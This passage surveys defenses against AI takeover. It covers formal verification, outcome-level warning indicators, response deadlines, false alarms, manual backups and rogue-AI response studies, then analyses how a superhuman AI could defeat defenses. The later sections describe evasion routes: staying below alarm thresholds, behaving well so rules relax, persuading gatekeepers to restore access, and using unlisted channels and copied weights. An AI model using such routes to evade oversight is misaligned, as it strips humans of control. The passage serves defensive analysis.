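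Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also coauthored *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, had made a bolder case the year before in *Provably Safe Systems*. They argued that even a superintelligence cannot do what is provably impossible, and proposed computer chips that would run only programs with a proof of safety. Laboratory machines and drones would work the same way. At each stage of a planned attack, some piece of equipment would stop because the required proof was missing.

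Their premise is true of mathematics, since no amount of intelligence can make a false theorem true. But a proof shows only that an action is impossible in a model, and a superintelligence could still take that action in reality if the model were wrong. Their plan also requires manufacturers everywhere to adopt such equipment, because an attacker would otherwise use older machines that work without a proof.

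### Modeling the physical world

Critics doubt that anyone can build the world models these proposals need. Under Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, a DNA synthesis machine would need a proof that a sequence is safe before making it. The proof would have to cover what the sequence might do over years in different people's bodies. A speaker in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, says this is like asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Scientists do not yet know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

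Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physical laws would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is poisonous, because that also depends on the present state of human cells, which scientists would have to measure or infer. Social effects are even harder to determine. Whether a chatbot's answer does harm can depend on who reads it, whom they tell and what those people do, and the developer may not know who any of them are.

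A buyer also needs to know that the DNA synthesis machine in the laboratory matches the one the proof describes. Mathematicians can check a proof about numbers without inspecting anything physical, but here an inspector has to examine the machine's parts and software, and keep checking that nobody has altered them.

Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model, one of which is that a world model should include its own uncertainty. The guarantee then becomes weaker where the model is less reliable. This avoids overstating the guarantee, but for something like the effects of a new virus, the result might be too weak to be useful.

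Proponents also argue that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which requires predicting the world well. If such prediction is possible, they say, so is an accurate enough world model. However, an attacker only has to predict the results of the plan it chooses, and it can choose a predictable one or adjust the plan as it goes along. A verifier needs a model that holds for every plan the system might attempt. A superintelligence might also understand the world in ways that people could neither reproduce nor check, just when they needed the model.

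Finally, they point out that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit so people can examine them. This is a good reason to prefer an explicit model to an implicit one. But some methods need far fewer assumptions than others. For example, a proof that an agent reads only the files in one folder requires no theory of biology or politics.

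Designers could also make systems easy to verify, instead of trying to verify existing ones. Kang and Kim recommend this for systems that contain AI agents, and CSER notes that programmers can write code with verification in mind. This is good advice for software and simple machines, but nobody can redesign cells or voters to make them easier to model.

The wider program was still mostly a research agenda in 2026. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder where Dalrymple worked, launched the Safeguarded AI program in 2024 to develop the approach. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists formal guarantees as a promising direction, but says current methods cannot give strong assurances about how the most advanced AI systems will behave.

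Some researchers hope that AI systems can learn world models that people can analyze formally. The position paper *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that this is feasible because earlier work has produced learned models whose error researchers can measure. Yu's survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that accurate predictions alone do not make such a model safe. An error in what the system observes or remembers can lead to an unsafe decision and can persist when the model updates itself.

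Specialists in AI security have a narrower use for proofs in mind. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, consulted more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, who ranked formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. The description of this priority gives preventing unauthorized copying of data as an example, which is much closer to Moon and Varshney's work than to a model of society. Permission frameworks for AI agents came third. (One of the paper's authors co-founded a company that could benefit from both recommendations, as the paper discloses.)

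### What proofs cost

Most software has no proof of correctness, largely because writing one used to take years. The usual example of such a proof is the one for seL4, the operating-system core that protected the helicopter in the HACMS trials. It is another chain of refinements. The researchers wrote an abstract specification of what the system should do, then a more detailed one, and proved that the C code does only what these allow. In the original proof, they assumed that the hardware, the compiler and a small amount of low-level code were correct.

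Gerwin Klein and his colleagues reported in 2009 that verifying the seL4 operating system kernel, about 8,700 lines of C, took about 20 person-years. Nearly half of that effort went into methods and tools that other projects could use. Even so, few companies would pay that much to verify ordinary software. Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that AI would make proofs much cheaper.

Each run in Moon and Varshney's test used between 1.6 million and 3.4 million tokens, the short pieces of text that AI models process. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, that would cost $16 to $34, excluding the work of designing the pipeline and its templates. A small proof can now be very cheap, but PocketFlow has only about 100 lines of code. The test cannot show what a proof for something the size of seL4 would cost, since larger programs have more parts that can affect one another.

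People also still have to read the specification, even when AI systems write the proofs. An AI system can produce a thousand pages of valid proof overnight, and a checker can confirm them in minutes, but somebody has to notice if one of the conditions applies to every item in an empty list, because such a condition is met whatever the system does. If people leave that to another AI system, they have to trust its judgment about what they meant.

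Moon and Varshney think the next step is applying their method to larger frameworks such as LangChain, which companies use to build commercial agents. They do not yet know whether it will work for interfaces with dozens of action types.

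## Detecting the outcome and keeping it reversible

Defenders who cannot prove that an attack will fail can still try to notice it in time. A smoke detector responds to a fire whether it began in the wiring or on the stove. A similar alarm for AI takeover would rely on outcome-level indicators, which measure progress toward takeover without identifying the method. The alarm would help only if people could still reverse that progress when it sounded.

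### Nuclear procedures after Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor through it. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, which the operators took to mean it had closed. They also inferred from another instrument that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. The leak lasted more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

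Emergency procedures at the time required operators to diagnose the accident, such as a leaking pipe or a broken steam line, and then follow the instructions for it. A wrong diagnosis led them to the wrong instructions, and an accident that nobody had planned for had no instructions.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission then required plants to improve their procedures. The new ones are built around critical safety functions, the things a plant must keep doing to contain its radioactive material, whatever has gone wrong. The version for reactors designed by Westinghouse has six, which operators check in this order:

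1. Keep the chain reaction stopped.
2. Keep the core cool.
3. Keep a working outlet for the heat.
4. Protect the reactor vessel from cracking.
5. Keep the containment building intact.
6. Keep the right amount of water in the cooling system.

Each function gets a color from green to red, based on the answers to a few yes-or-no questions about instrument readings. If the temperature at the top of the core passes 1,200°F, for example, core cooling turns red and the operators start restoring it at once, even if they don't know where the water is going. Plants also kept their instructions for particular accidents, because these are more efficient when the diagnosis is clear.

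Engineers can rely on such a short list because it comes from physics. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the reaction stops, and radioactive material escapes in large amounts only if the barriers around it fail. Nobody has derived a comparable list for keeping humans in control of AI.

Operators who detect that a function has failed also need the means to restore it. At Fukushima in 2011, the operators knew they had to cool the reactors, but a tsunami had destroyed most of the power supplies they needed. American plants have since bought portable pumps and generators that their staff can connect regardless of what caused the failure.

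### Looking for anything that spreads

Most disease surveillance tests for known pathogens. Metagenomic surveillance instead reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as a sample of sewage. One way to spot a threat is to look for any genetic sequence whose share keeps growing from one sample to the next. This can work for a virus that nobody has seen before, because a virus has to spread to cause a pandemic.

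Suppose infections double every d days. A laboratory that can detect a virus when it is f times rarer finds it earlier by:

- time gained = d × log₂ f

If infections double every three days, a test that is ten times as sensitive detects the outbreak about ten days earlier. The laboratory has to read roughly ten times as many genetic fragments to achieve this, so each doubling of the sequencing bill gains only three days. The same calculation applies to AI agents that copy themselves. If their number doubled every hour, a detector ten times as sensitive would find them a little over three hours earlier.

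By the end of 2025, an American network called CASPER was sequencing sewage from more than two dozen sites and reading about a billion genetic fragments per sample. At an illustrative price of $1,000 per billion fragments, sequencing one sample a day would cost each site $365,000 a year, before staff and transport. The sensitivity of this sequencing is uncertain. Simon Grimm and colleagues compared several wastewater studies and estimated that the share of fragments from the COVID-19 virus would differ several-hundredfold between them at the same infection rate.

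They also found that laboratories could cut the cost more than twentyfold by first concentrating the genetic material of respiratory viruses. But this step uses probes for known viruses, so a sufficiently unfamiliar virus could be missing from the concentrated sample. The cheaper method therefore relies partly on a list of known viruses, which metagenomic surveillance was meant to avoid.

### Signs of a takeover in progress

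Published warning systems for AI mostly look for suspicious behavior. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) borrow a method that intelligence agencies use to anticipate attacks. They propose a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5 and seven indicators, including deception, manipulation, self-preservation and unauthorized acquisition of resources. At Level 1, the behavior appears only in research. Level 4 includes widespread incidents in real use, or three or more indicators appearing together in a single case.

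After the security incidents of summer 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* applied the method and found a worrying convergence of behaviors. Such a scale helps track what AI systems have already done. However, observers can count deception only if they recognize it, and a gradual handover of power may involve no deception. Level 5 also comes too late to serve as a warning, because by then control mechanisms are fundamentally compromised and corrective measures do not work.

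Outcome-level indicators would measure what AI systems hold and what people can still do. The table gives five candidates.

| Indicator | What to measure | Who could measure it | Practice in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaccounted computing | Chips produced, minus chips whose location and user someone has confirmed | Chipmakers, cloud companies, governments | Companies track their own chips; no complete public account is known |
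| Unauthorized copies of a model | Data leaving the computers that hold the weights; copies running elsewhere | Developers, cloud companies | Some developers monitor outgoing data; no systematic search elsewhere is known |
| Unexplained flows of money or electricity | Payments and power use with no identified person or purpose behind them | Banks, tax authorities, grid operators | Banks look for money laundering and grid operators measure demand, but neither is known to track AI control |
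| Loss of tested shutdown ability | Share of drills in which people switch off AI systems and keep services running | Operators, regulators | Some industries test backups; no economy-wide test is known |
| Decision rights leaving human hands | Share of important decisions that no person could realistically refuse | Employers, auditors, regulators | No national measure is known |

An inventory of a country's AI chips can miss enough of them to run a large secret project. If the country has 10 million chips and the inventory is accurate to within 1%, 100,000 chips could disappear without a clear discrepancy. Inspectors could reduce this margin of error by comparing shipments with inventories and using chips that report their location.

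Copied models can be hard to detect because large transfers don't always attract attention. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) lists four breaches in which an organization failed to promptly detect the loss of hundreds of gigabytes. A developer may watch its own outgoing data closely, but once a copy has left, finding it depends on other people's networks, which are often monitored much less closely.

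Tracking money has limits, because an AI system could earn it lawfully and keep it in a cooperative person's account. Banks would have to find out who makes the decisions about an account as well as whose name is on it. Heavy electricity use is harder to hide, but a meter cannot show whether a data center is being used for its owners' purposes.

A shutdown drill has to test both whether the switch works and whether people can manage without the system. The European Union already requires banks to test their continuity plans and to have exit plans for the technology suppliers that support critical functions. In a similar test for AI, a hospital might run for a day without its AI systems and record which services stopped.

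Measures of decision rights can easily mislead. A company could report that a person approves every action even if those approvals have become routine, as they did for users of Claude Code. Carlucci and colleagues suggest more informative figures for AI companies, such as the volume of AI-written code relative to reviewers' capacity, and the number and age of exceptions to access rules. Regulation doesn't generally require companies to report these. Carlucci and colleagues would have companies share the details with an auditor in confidence and publish only summaries, because the details could help an attacker.

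No single organization can measure all five indicators. In the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, the official who led the US cybersecurity agency from 2021 to 2025 proposes a council that would assess warning signs together. It would look for the most dangerous plausible explanation and decide what to do in case it was true. A council that saw both a small discrepancy in chips and an odd pattern of payments might be concerned even if each looked harmless to the people who found it.

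### Enough time to act

Let every time run from the moment a dangerous change begins. People can reverse the change only if:

- detection time + response time < time until the change is irreversible

Suppose a monitor takes 30 minutes to flag an AI system's action, managers take two hours to decide to reverse it, and engineers take one hour to do so, for a total of 3.5 hours. They would have 20.5 hours to spare if the action became irreversible after a day, but they would be too late if it became irreversible after an hour. Even an instant alarm wouldn't be enough in the second case, because deciding and acting take three hours.

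If the alarm can stop the system automatically, the two hours for a decision are no longer needed, but detection and action still take 1.5 hours (30 minutes and an hour, respectively). The engineers would also have to act in less than 30 minutes. Otherwise the company has to prevent or slow the change, because it cannot react quickly enough.

The 30-minute delay is realistic. Carlucci and colleagues take the figure from OpenAI's March 2026 account of how it monitors its internal programming agents, a system that covered about 99.9% of their traffic. They also note that OpenAI and Anthropic both describe reviewing sessions after they finish. Some agents work for hours or even a day at a time. If an agent does something dangerous in the first minute of a ten-hour session, and the monitor flags it 30 minutes after the session ends, detection takes about 10.5 hours and the full response about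 13.5. The company would still meet the one-day deadline, but with a much smaller margin. The agent's code might also enter the company's software before the warning arrives.

Allowing two hours for a decision works only if somebody has the authority to make it. In the public safety frameworks and laws they examined, Carlucci and colleagues found a named role that could expand a model's deployment before a full audit, but none that could restrict it. The documents mention pausing or restricting a model without naming who would do it. The finding covers only the public record, so companies may have assigned this job privately. If a company has not, its managers could spend the two hours finding out who is allowed to decide.

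In a gradual takeover, the deadline for responding may be years away, but the response may also take years. Suppose a country notices that AI systems run most of its electricity grid, and that training enough human operators would take three years. If the last experienced instructors retire in two years, the country has detected the problem too late. Waiting for clearer evidence lets dependence grow, which brings the deadline closer and makes the response take longer.

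### False alarms

Suppose a government monitors 1,000 sites, and each has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm on any given day:

- expected false alarms = 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 per day

If one real attack occurs in ten years and the monitor detects it, investigators will have received one real alarm and about 3,650 false ones. They would probably have stopped responding quickly long before the real one arrived. Stix and colleagues warn that without a clear definition of loss of control, people may "cry wolf" over lesser events and make the danger seem speculative. According to Carlucci and colleagues, OpenAI's monitoring alone led to about 1,000 moderate-severity escalations in five months, or nearly seven a day.

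The government could wait to act until two independent indicators give an alarm at the same site on the same day. If each has a 0.1% false-alarm rate, the expected number of false alarms falls to 1,000 × 0.001² = 0.001 per day, or about one every 2.7 years. But if each indicator catches 90% of real attacks, the pair catches only 81%. As with multiple barriers, a shared cause of failure would remove much of the benefit.

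The more false alarms there are, the less each response can cost. If acting on the one real alarm would prevent a loss of $1 trillion, then acting on all 3,651 alarms is worthwhile only if each response costs less than about $274 million. Temporarily disconnecting a data center might meet that limit, but shutting down a national grid would not. Nobody can put a reliable price on a takeover, but whatever the figure, a society with good backups can act on weaker evidence because each response costs it less.

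In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) sorts responses by how much damage they would cause. Class 0 measures affect at most one data center. Class 1 measures restrict infrastructure such as computing clusters, networks and robots. Class 2 measures shut down critical infrastructure on a wide scale, including electricity, and could disrupt food, water and medical supplies for billions of people. Gruetzemacher proposes using a class of measures only when the damage from the incident is roughly as great as the damage the measures would cause.

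Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidents that unfold too quickly for people to decide how to respond. Circuit breakers act automatically and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges already use them to halt trading when prices fall too quickly. If someone tampers with a breaker, it should disconnect the system. Defending against a deliberate adversary calls for measures that officials authorize step by step and keep in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. Gruetzemacher generally opposes automatic triggers for these measures because a false alarm would be very destructive, but says they may be useful if AI systems have already weakened people's ability to order a shutdown.

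### Keeping a way back

Defenders can also extend the deadline by making changes easier to undo. Dubber and Lazar recommend that human operators be able to take back local control of water and energy systems when the systems' networks are disabled or untrustworthy. They also want copies of critical records and means of communication that don't depend on computers. None of these measures requires knowing how the network failed.

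Backups are expensive to maintain and bring in no revenue while the main system works. Dubber and Lazar observe that similar advice has long existed, but organizations often neglect it because of the cost or because they trust their digital defenses. Skills also disappear faster than equipment. A hospital can keep paper forms in a cupboard for ten years, but they are of little use if none of its current staff has run a ward with them.

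Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, has developed a method for deciding what to protect first. Its consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering starts by assuming that a determined attacker will get in. Engineers then take four steps:

1. Choose the few consequences the organization could not tolerate.
2. Map the equipment, people and information on which each one depends.
3. Work out how an attacker could cause it.
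4. Change the system so that the consequence cannot happen, or does much less harm.

For example, a water company might decide that it can't tolerate a burst main that cuts off a city, and install a mechanical valve that opens when the pressure gets too high. If the valve has no electronic controls, no computer command can keep it shut, so the protection doesn't depend on which program sent the dangerous command. The third step relies on a list of attacks, but the valve also works against attacks missing from that list. The method can't help with a consequence the engineers didn't think of in the first step.

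Protection against disease can work in a similar way. Respirators and air filters remove particles without identifying what they carry, and ultraviolet light can inactivate many kinds of microbe. If each infected person would otherwise infect R others, and protection prevents a fraction e of those infections, the outbreak shrinks when:

- R × (1 − e) < 1, which means e > 1 − 1/R

For R = 3, protection has to prevent more than two-thirds of infections, and for R = 10, more than nine-tenths. If people already had enough respirators, they could start using them before anyone had identified the pathogen or made a vaccine. Respirators would do little against a disease that spread through food or insects.

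### Responding to a rogue AI

Two studies from RAND, an American research organization, examine what governments could do after losing control of an AI system. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) concentrates on preparation and coordination. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of the main needs that emerged was a way to identify who or what was responsible. Officials may want to know this before they choose a response, which would add to the time they need.

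Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers an extreme case in which a dangerous AI system has already spread around the world, or soon will. The paper examines three responses that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone:

- **Electromagnetic pulse.** Nuclear explosions at high altitude would damage electronics on the ground. Each would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take around 150. Buildings would shield many computers, while the damage to power grids could cripple human efforts to recover. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for an attack.
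- **Shutting down the internet.** This could slow the AI system's spread and coordination, but the internet has too many redundant connections for a shutdown to be fully effective, and people depend on it for essential services.
- **Specialized AI tools.** Defenders could release programs that hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computing resources. These are speculative, might not work against a sophisticated opponent, and could get out of control themselves.

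Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably and that preventing such a situation matters most. The paper deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centers. Those might still work before the system spreads, so the conclusion also supports early detection.

Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper for RAND, is more hopeful about preparation. An AI system operating on a global scale needs data centers, networks, electricity, factories and robots. People can interrupt these without knowing where every copy of the system is, though the disruption would affect everyone else. Before restoring service, they would have to remove the system, because dormant copies could restart once the networks and power returned. If they could not be sure they had found every copy, they might have to replace much of the equipment or leave it disconnected.

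Gruetzemacher wants governments to ensure that recovery stays possible, even if it would require extreme sacrifices. For example, large energy systems would keep physical shutdown controls that no cyberattack could bypass, and robots would stop working unless human-controlled equipment regularly renewed their authorization. These measures don't require people to outthink a superintelligence. But Gruetzemacher also wants experts to draw up and continually update an exhaustive list of the conditions that keep recovery possible, and that list could also be incomplete.

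### Extinction and disempowerment

These protections are better suited to preventing extinction than disempowerment. To kill everyone, an attacker has to attack people's bodies directly or deprive them of necessities such as air, water, food and warmth. Defenders can stockpile respirators and grain without knowing who will threaten the supply. Protecting only some people still helps, because humanity survives if enough people do, and survivors may be able to rebuild.

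Disempowerment can leave all those supplies intact. A hand-operated water pump keeps a town alive equally well under an elected government or one that takes orders from AI systems. People would also have more trouble agreeing to resist. Nearly everyone wants to stop a plague, but many would benefit from handing decisions to AI systems, and some would object to taking them back. Gruetzemacher describes a "slow capture," resembling the Handover route, in which people's skills and oversight institutions decline over years.

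Manual backups give some protection against this. A country that can run its grid without AI can switch its AI systems off and still have electricity, and an AI system cannot gain power by threatening to stop work that people can do themselves. But the country also needs officials who are willing and free to switch the systems off. Emergency powers could make matters worse if the people who held them were acting for an AI system. Gruetzemacher says a recovery would be inadequate if it restored infrastructure but concentrated power.

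### Staying below the alarm

An attacker that knows which indicators people watch can avoid triggering an alarm. Suppose an alarm sounds when AI systems gain control of more than 2% of a country's electricity supply in a year. An attacker could take 1.9% a year and hold 38% after twenty years. It could also grow legitimately, by winning contracts with a cheaper and better service, so investigators would find nothing wrong.

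The best defense against a gradual takeover is to measure the total share of a system that AI controls, as well as how fast that share is growing, and to act on the total without requiring proof of wrongdoing. For example, a regulator could bar AI systems from running more than 10% of the grid until human operators have passed a drill without them, with further drills at 20%, 30% and so on. The limit would apply whether AI systems gained control lawfully or by theft. People could still use AI, because passing each drill would show that they can take the work back. They would have to agree on the limits early, since each increase will look harmless and many customers will want it.

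Staying below an alarm's threshold also slows an attacker down. Gruetzemacher suggests that an AI system may take significant risks if it expects its developers to replace it soon. Slow growth is a poor option for such a system, so the alarm has a better chance of catching it. An attacker that can wait for decades has little reason to rush, so the alarm is less likely to catch it.

Measuring totals works only for kinds of power that somebody measures. In the Capture route, AI systems gain power through officials who act on their behalf. The share of the grid that AI systems run might not change, and humans would still sign every decision.

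## How a superhuman attacker could defeat the assumptions

Every defense against takeover relies on assumptions, for example that a list of channels is complete or that nobody will lift a restriction. Some of these assumptions are probably false. Most attackers never discover which ones are false, but a superintelligence might discover them all. A defense is more likely to survive such an attacker if fewer of its assumptions are false, and in a small enough system they might all be true.

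### The argument that no defense would hold

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, has long argued that people could not rely on confining a superintelligence. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made their case to general readers in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the book argues that anyone who builds superhuman AI will lose control of it by default. *Resources for Chapter 6*, the web page for the chapter "We'd Lose", calls trying to counter or contain superintelligent AIs "a dicey affair". Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) groups confinement, limits on a system's abilities and automatic tripwires as "capability control", and treats them as temporary measures at best.

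The argument has three premises:

- The world offers far more options than people know about.
- A superintelligence searches those options better than people do.
- One success is enough.

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, names the problem of unknown options. An agent is cognitively uncontainable when people can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds or make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the setting. A beginner can't foresee a strong chess program's moves, but knows that it won't knock the board over.

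Real settings usually contain more options than they seem to. *Almost all real-world domains are rich*, an article on Arbital, a website that Yudkowsky wrote for, lists ways to win a real game of chess that aren't chess moves, such as annoying the opponent, bribing the referees, or switching the pieces when nobody is looking. The article suggests assuming at least a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence is uncontainable if it can do anything more than report whether mathematical statements are provable.

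People might not recognize some options even if they saw them. Yudkowsky imagines showing a sketch of an air conditioner to someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. This person would understand running cold river water over nearby surfaces, but the sketch would mean nothing to them because they wouldn't know the facts that explain why an air conditioner works.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy treats this kind of unpredictability as one of the impossibility results of AI safety. He defines it as people's inability to predict precisely and consistently what a system will do. But people can sometimes limit a system they can't predict. For example, a lottery machine that holds balls numbered 1 to 49 can't release number 50, even though nobody knows which ball it will release next.

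Rare weaknesses matter more when the attacker is better at finding them. MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue by Yudkowsky, describes a computer that accepts one kilobyte of input at a time, which allows about 10²⁴⁰⁰ different inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave, only one input in 10²³⁰⁰ is dangerous, and someone trying a billion random inputs per second would not hit one before the end of the universe. But an attacker who understands the system may be able to work out a dangerous input directly.

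An attacker needs to succeed only once if people can't undo the result. The book, according to Adler's review, draws a comparison with space probes. Engineers can only approximate Martian conditions in their tests, so the real landing may expose a mistake that destroys the craft. Developers would similarly have to test a container for superintelligence on weaker systems, and they would have little experience to draw on. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a sequel to the first dialogue, a security expert treats it as serious when a system is so new that its builders have to invent their own best practices.

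These premises alone don't prove that the attacker wins, because the system must also have a weakness. Yudkowsky accepts this. In the first dialogue, his security expert explains that if a system has no ways of misbehaving, it doesn't matter how clever the enemy is. The argument therefore also relies on experience, which suggests that complicated systems nearly always contain mistakes their designers missed. OpenAI's test environment and the Lean proof checker both contained such mistakes in 2026.

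### The nearest unblocked strategy

An attacker whose best plan is blocked can switch to the next best. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates this with an AI system whose goal is to make people happy. It first plans to give them heroin. The programmers penalize that, so it plans to use cocaine. They penalize every drug on the official list, so it looks for a new one. When they forbid it to administer drugs by force, it considers paying people to do so. Each new plan is about the smallest change from the previous one that gets around the new rule.

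Let S be the plans available to the system, B the ones people have blocked, and V(x) how well plan x serves its goal. The system chooses:

- the plan x in S \ B with the highest V(x)

Blocking one plan achieves little if the system has many others that are nearly as good. As the system becomes more capable, it has more plans to choose from, while the set of blocked plans stays the same until someone notices a new problem.

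The article gives three conditions under which a system is likely to keep replacing forbidden plans with similar ones: the system searches for whatever achieves its goal, the setting is too complicated for people to describe all the similar plans, and nobody can define exactly what people value. A programmer who forbids a tic-tac-toe player to take the center square doesn't have this problem, because no other square is a close substitute.

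Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that he saw this mainly as a reason not to build systems that pursue an explicitly defined goal. He doubted that sensible developers would try to repair such a design with penalties. His answer may help people build an AI system that doesn't look for loopholes, but it doesn't help a defender who starts by assuming that the system is already looking for them.

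Arbital itself recommends letting AI systems use only approved kinds of strategy, as on a permission list, instead of everything that nobody has forbidden. The nearest unblocked strategy problem is therefore a much stronger argument against blocklists than against limiting what a system can reach.

### Five ways through

A defense that doesn't depend on a list of routes can still fail in several ways.

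| Way through | Assumption that fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unlisted channel | The list of connections to the outside is complete | A technician regularly carries an isolated computer's error logs to a computer that is online |
| Incomplete specification | Obeying the rule prevents the harm | A hospital limits the size of each dose of a drug but not the number of doses |
| Unknown physics | Known science covers everything the system can do | Engineers block every kind of signal they know of, but a material in the wall carries another kind |
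| Persuasion | The people in charge will keep the restriction | An operator restores network access after the AI system warns that patients will otherwise die |
| Slow erosion | The rule will stay as strict as it was | A company grants one permanent exception a month and has 60 after five years |

Reviewers can look for missing channels and incomplete specifications. They can't check a defense against undiscovered physics, but they can choose which physical laws to rely on. An air conditioner would have astonished someone in the 11th century, but it still stops without power. Undiscovered technology will probably need energy too, so cutting a computer's power is more likely to work than trying to block every signal it might send.

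Persuasion and erosion can defeat a defense that has no technical flaw by leading its owner to remove it. Erosion doesn't require an attacker, as the growth in Claude's access at Anthropic shows.

A patient attacker could encourage a company to relax its rules just by behaving well. Suppose a harmless system and a hostile one waiting for more access would both certainly get through a year without an incident. A year without incidents would then give the company no evidence about which system it has, but the company would probably still take it as a reason to relax the rules.

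### Playing the gatekeeper

In 2002, Yudkowsky played two games to test whether a confined AI could talk its way out. He played the AI, and another person played a gatekeeper who could release it. They had to talk for at least two hours. If he failed to get out, Yudkowsky would pay the gatekeeper $10 in the first game and $20 in the second. Both gatekeepers released him. The players agreed to keep the conversations secret, so nobody else knows how he did it.

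Later games had mixed results. *AI in a Box Experiment*, a personal blog post by Stephen, reports that Yudkowsky won only one of three further games at higher stakes. Tuxedage argues in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* that winning as the AI is much easier than people assume. *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* describes losing to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting.

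These games are only anecdotal evidence, because the few players chose to take part and outsiders can't examine what they said. The rules also differ from real life in ways that could favor either side. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* explains that the AI player can't offer real bribes and that the gatekeeper has to keep talking for the full two hours. A real AI system might have something to offer, but a real gatekeeper could leave the room or ask colleagues for advice. The games do show that some gatekeepers lost even though they could have won by refusing for two hours.

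### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) provides much better evidence about persuasion, though it did not test gatekeepers. In four experiments, AI models and humans tried to persuade 6,923 people over 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

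The human persuaders included elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The best performers could win up to £1,000. The AI models still changed opinions more than every group of humans:

| Human persuaders | Average change they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
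| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let the debaters practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount.

Much of the AI models' lead came from replying faster and at greater length. They replied in less than a second with messages averaging 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Under these limits, the AI also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Conversations with more claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were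 about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average, and those who talked to professional canvassers gave 6.6 pence more. The effects on opinion and donations mostly faded. In a follow-up of the first three experiments 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. After about four and a half months, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations.

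Hackenburg and colleagues tested paid volunteers in online surveys, not trained gatekeepers. The volunteers had no duty to resist persuasion and at most £1 to lose. Someone who becomes less opposed to a policy after a friendly chat might still refuse to break a security rule, particularly if they are trained to ignore arguments and follow a procedure. The experiments also didn't include a superintelligent model, so they don't show how persuasive one would be.

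The effects fade, but that helps defenders little, because a gatekeeper has to be persuaded only long enough to open the door and may not be able to close it after changing their mind. The result for slower, shorter messages is more useful to defenders, because operators can limit how much an AI system writes, but the restricted AI was still about as persuasive as a well-coached champion debater.

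### Games that extra intelligence cannot win

Some games are so simple that a superintelligence could not find a better strategy than people already know. In tic-tac-toe, there are at most 9! = 362,880 orders in which to fill the nine squares, and a person who knows the basic strategies can always force a draw, even against a superintelligence.

A defense with no false assumptions would work the same way, and one with few would limit what intelligence could gain. Suppose a defense rests on k assumptions, each false with probability p. An attacker finds any particular false assumption with probability f, and needs only one to get through. If all these chances are independent:

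- chance that the attacker gets through = 1 − (1 − pf)ᵏ

With p = 1%, this gives:

| Number of assumptions | Attacker finds 5% of the false ones | Attacker finds all the false ones |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25% | 4.9% |
| 20 | 1.0% | 18% |
| 100 | 4.9% | 63% |

A superhuman attacker is far more dangerous than an ordinary one in every row of the table, but f can't rise above 1. Once an attacker finds every false assumption, more intelligence doesn't improve its chances. The defender can still reduce the risk by relying on fewer assumptions.

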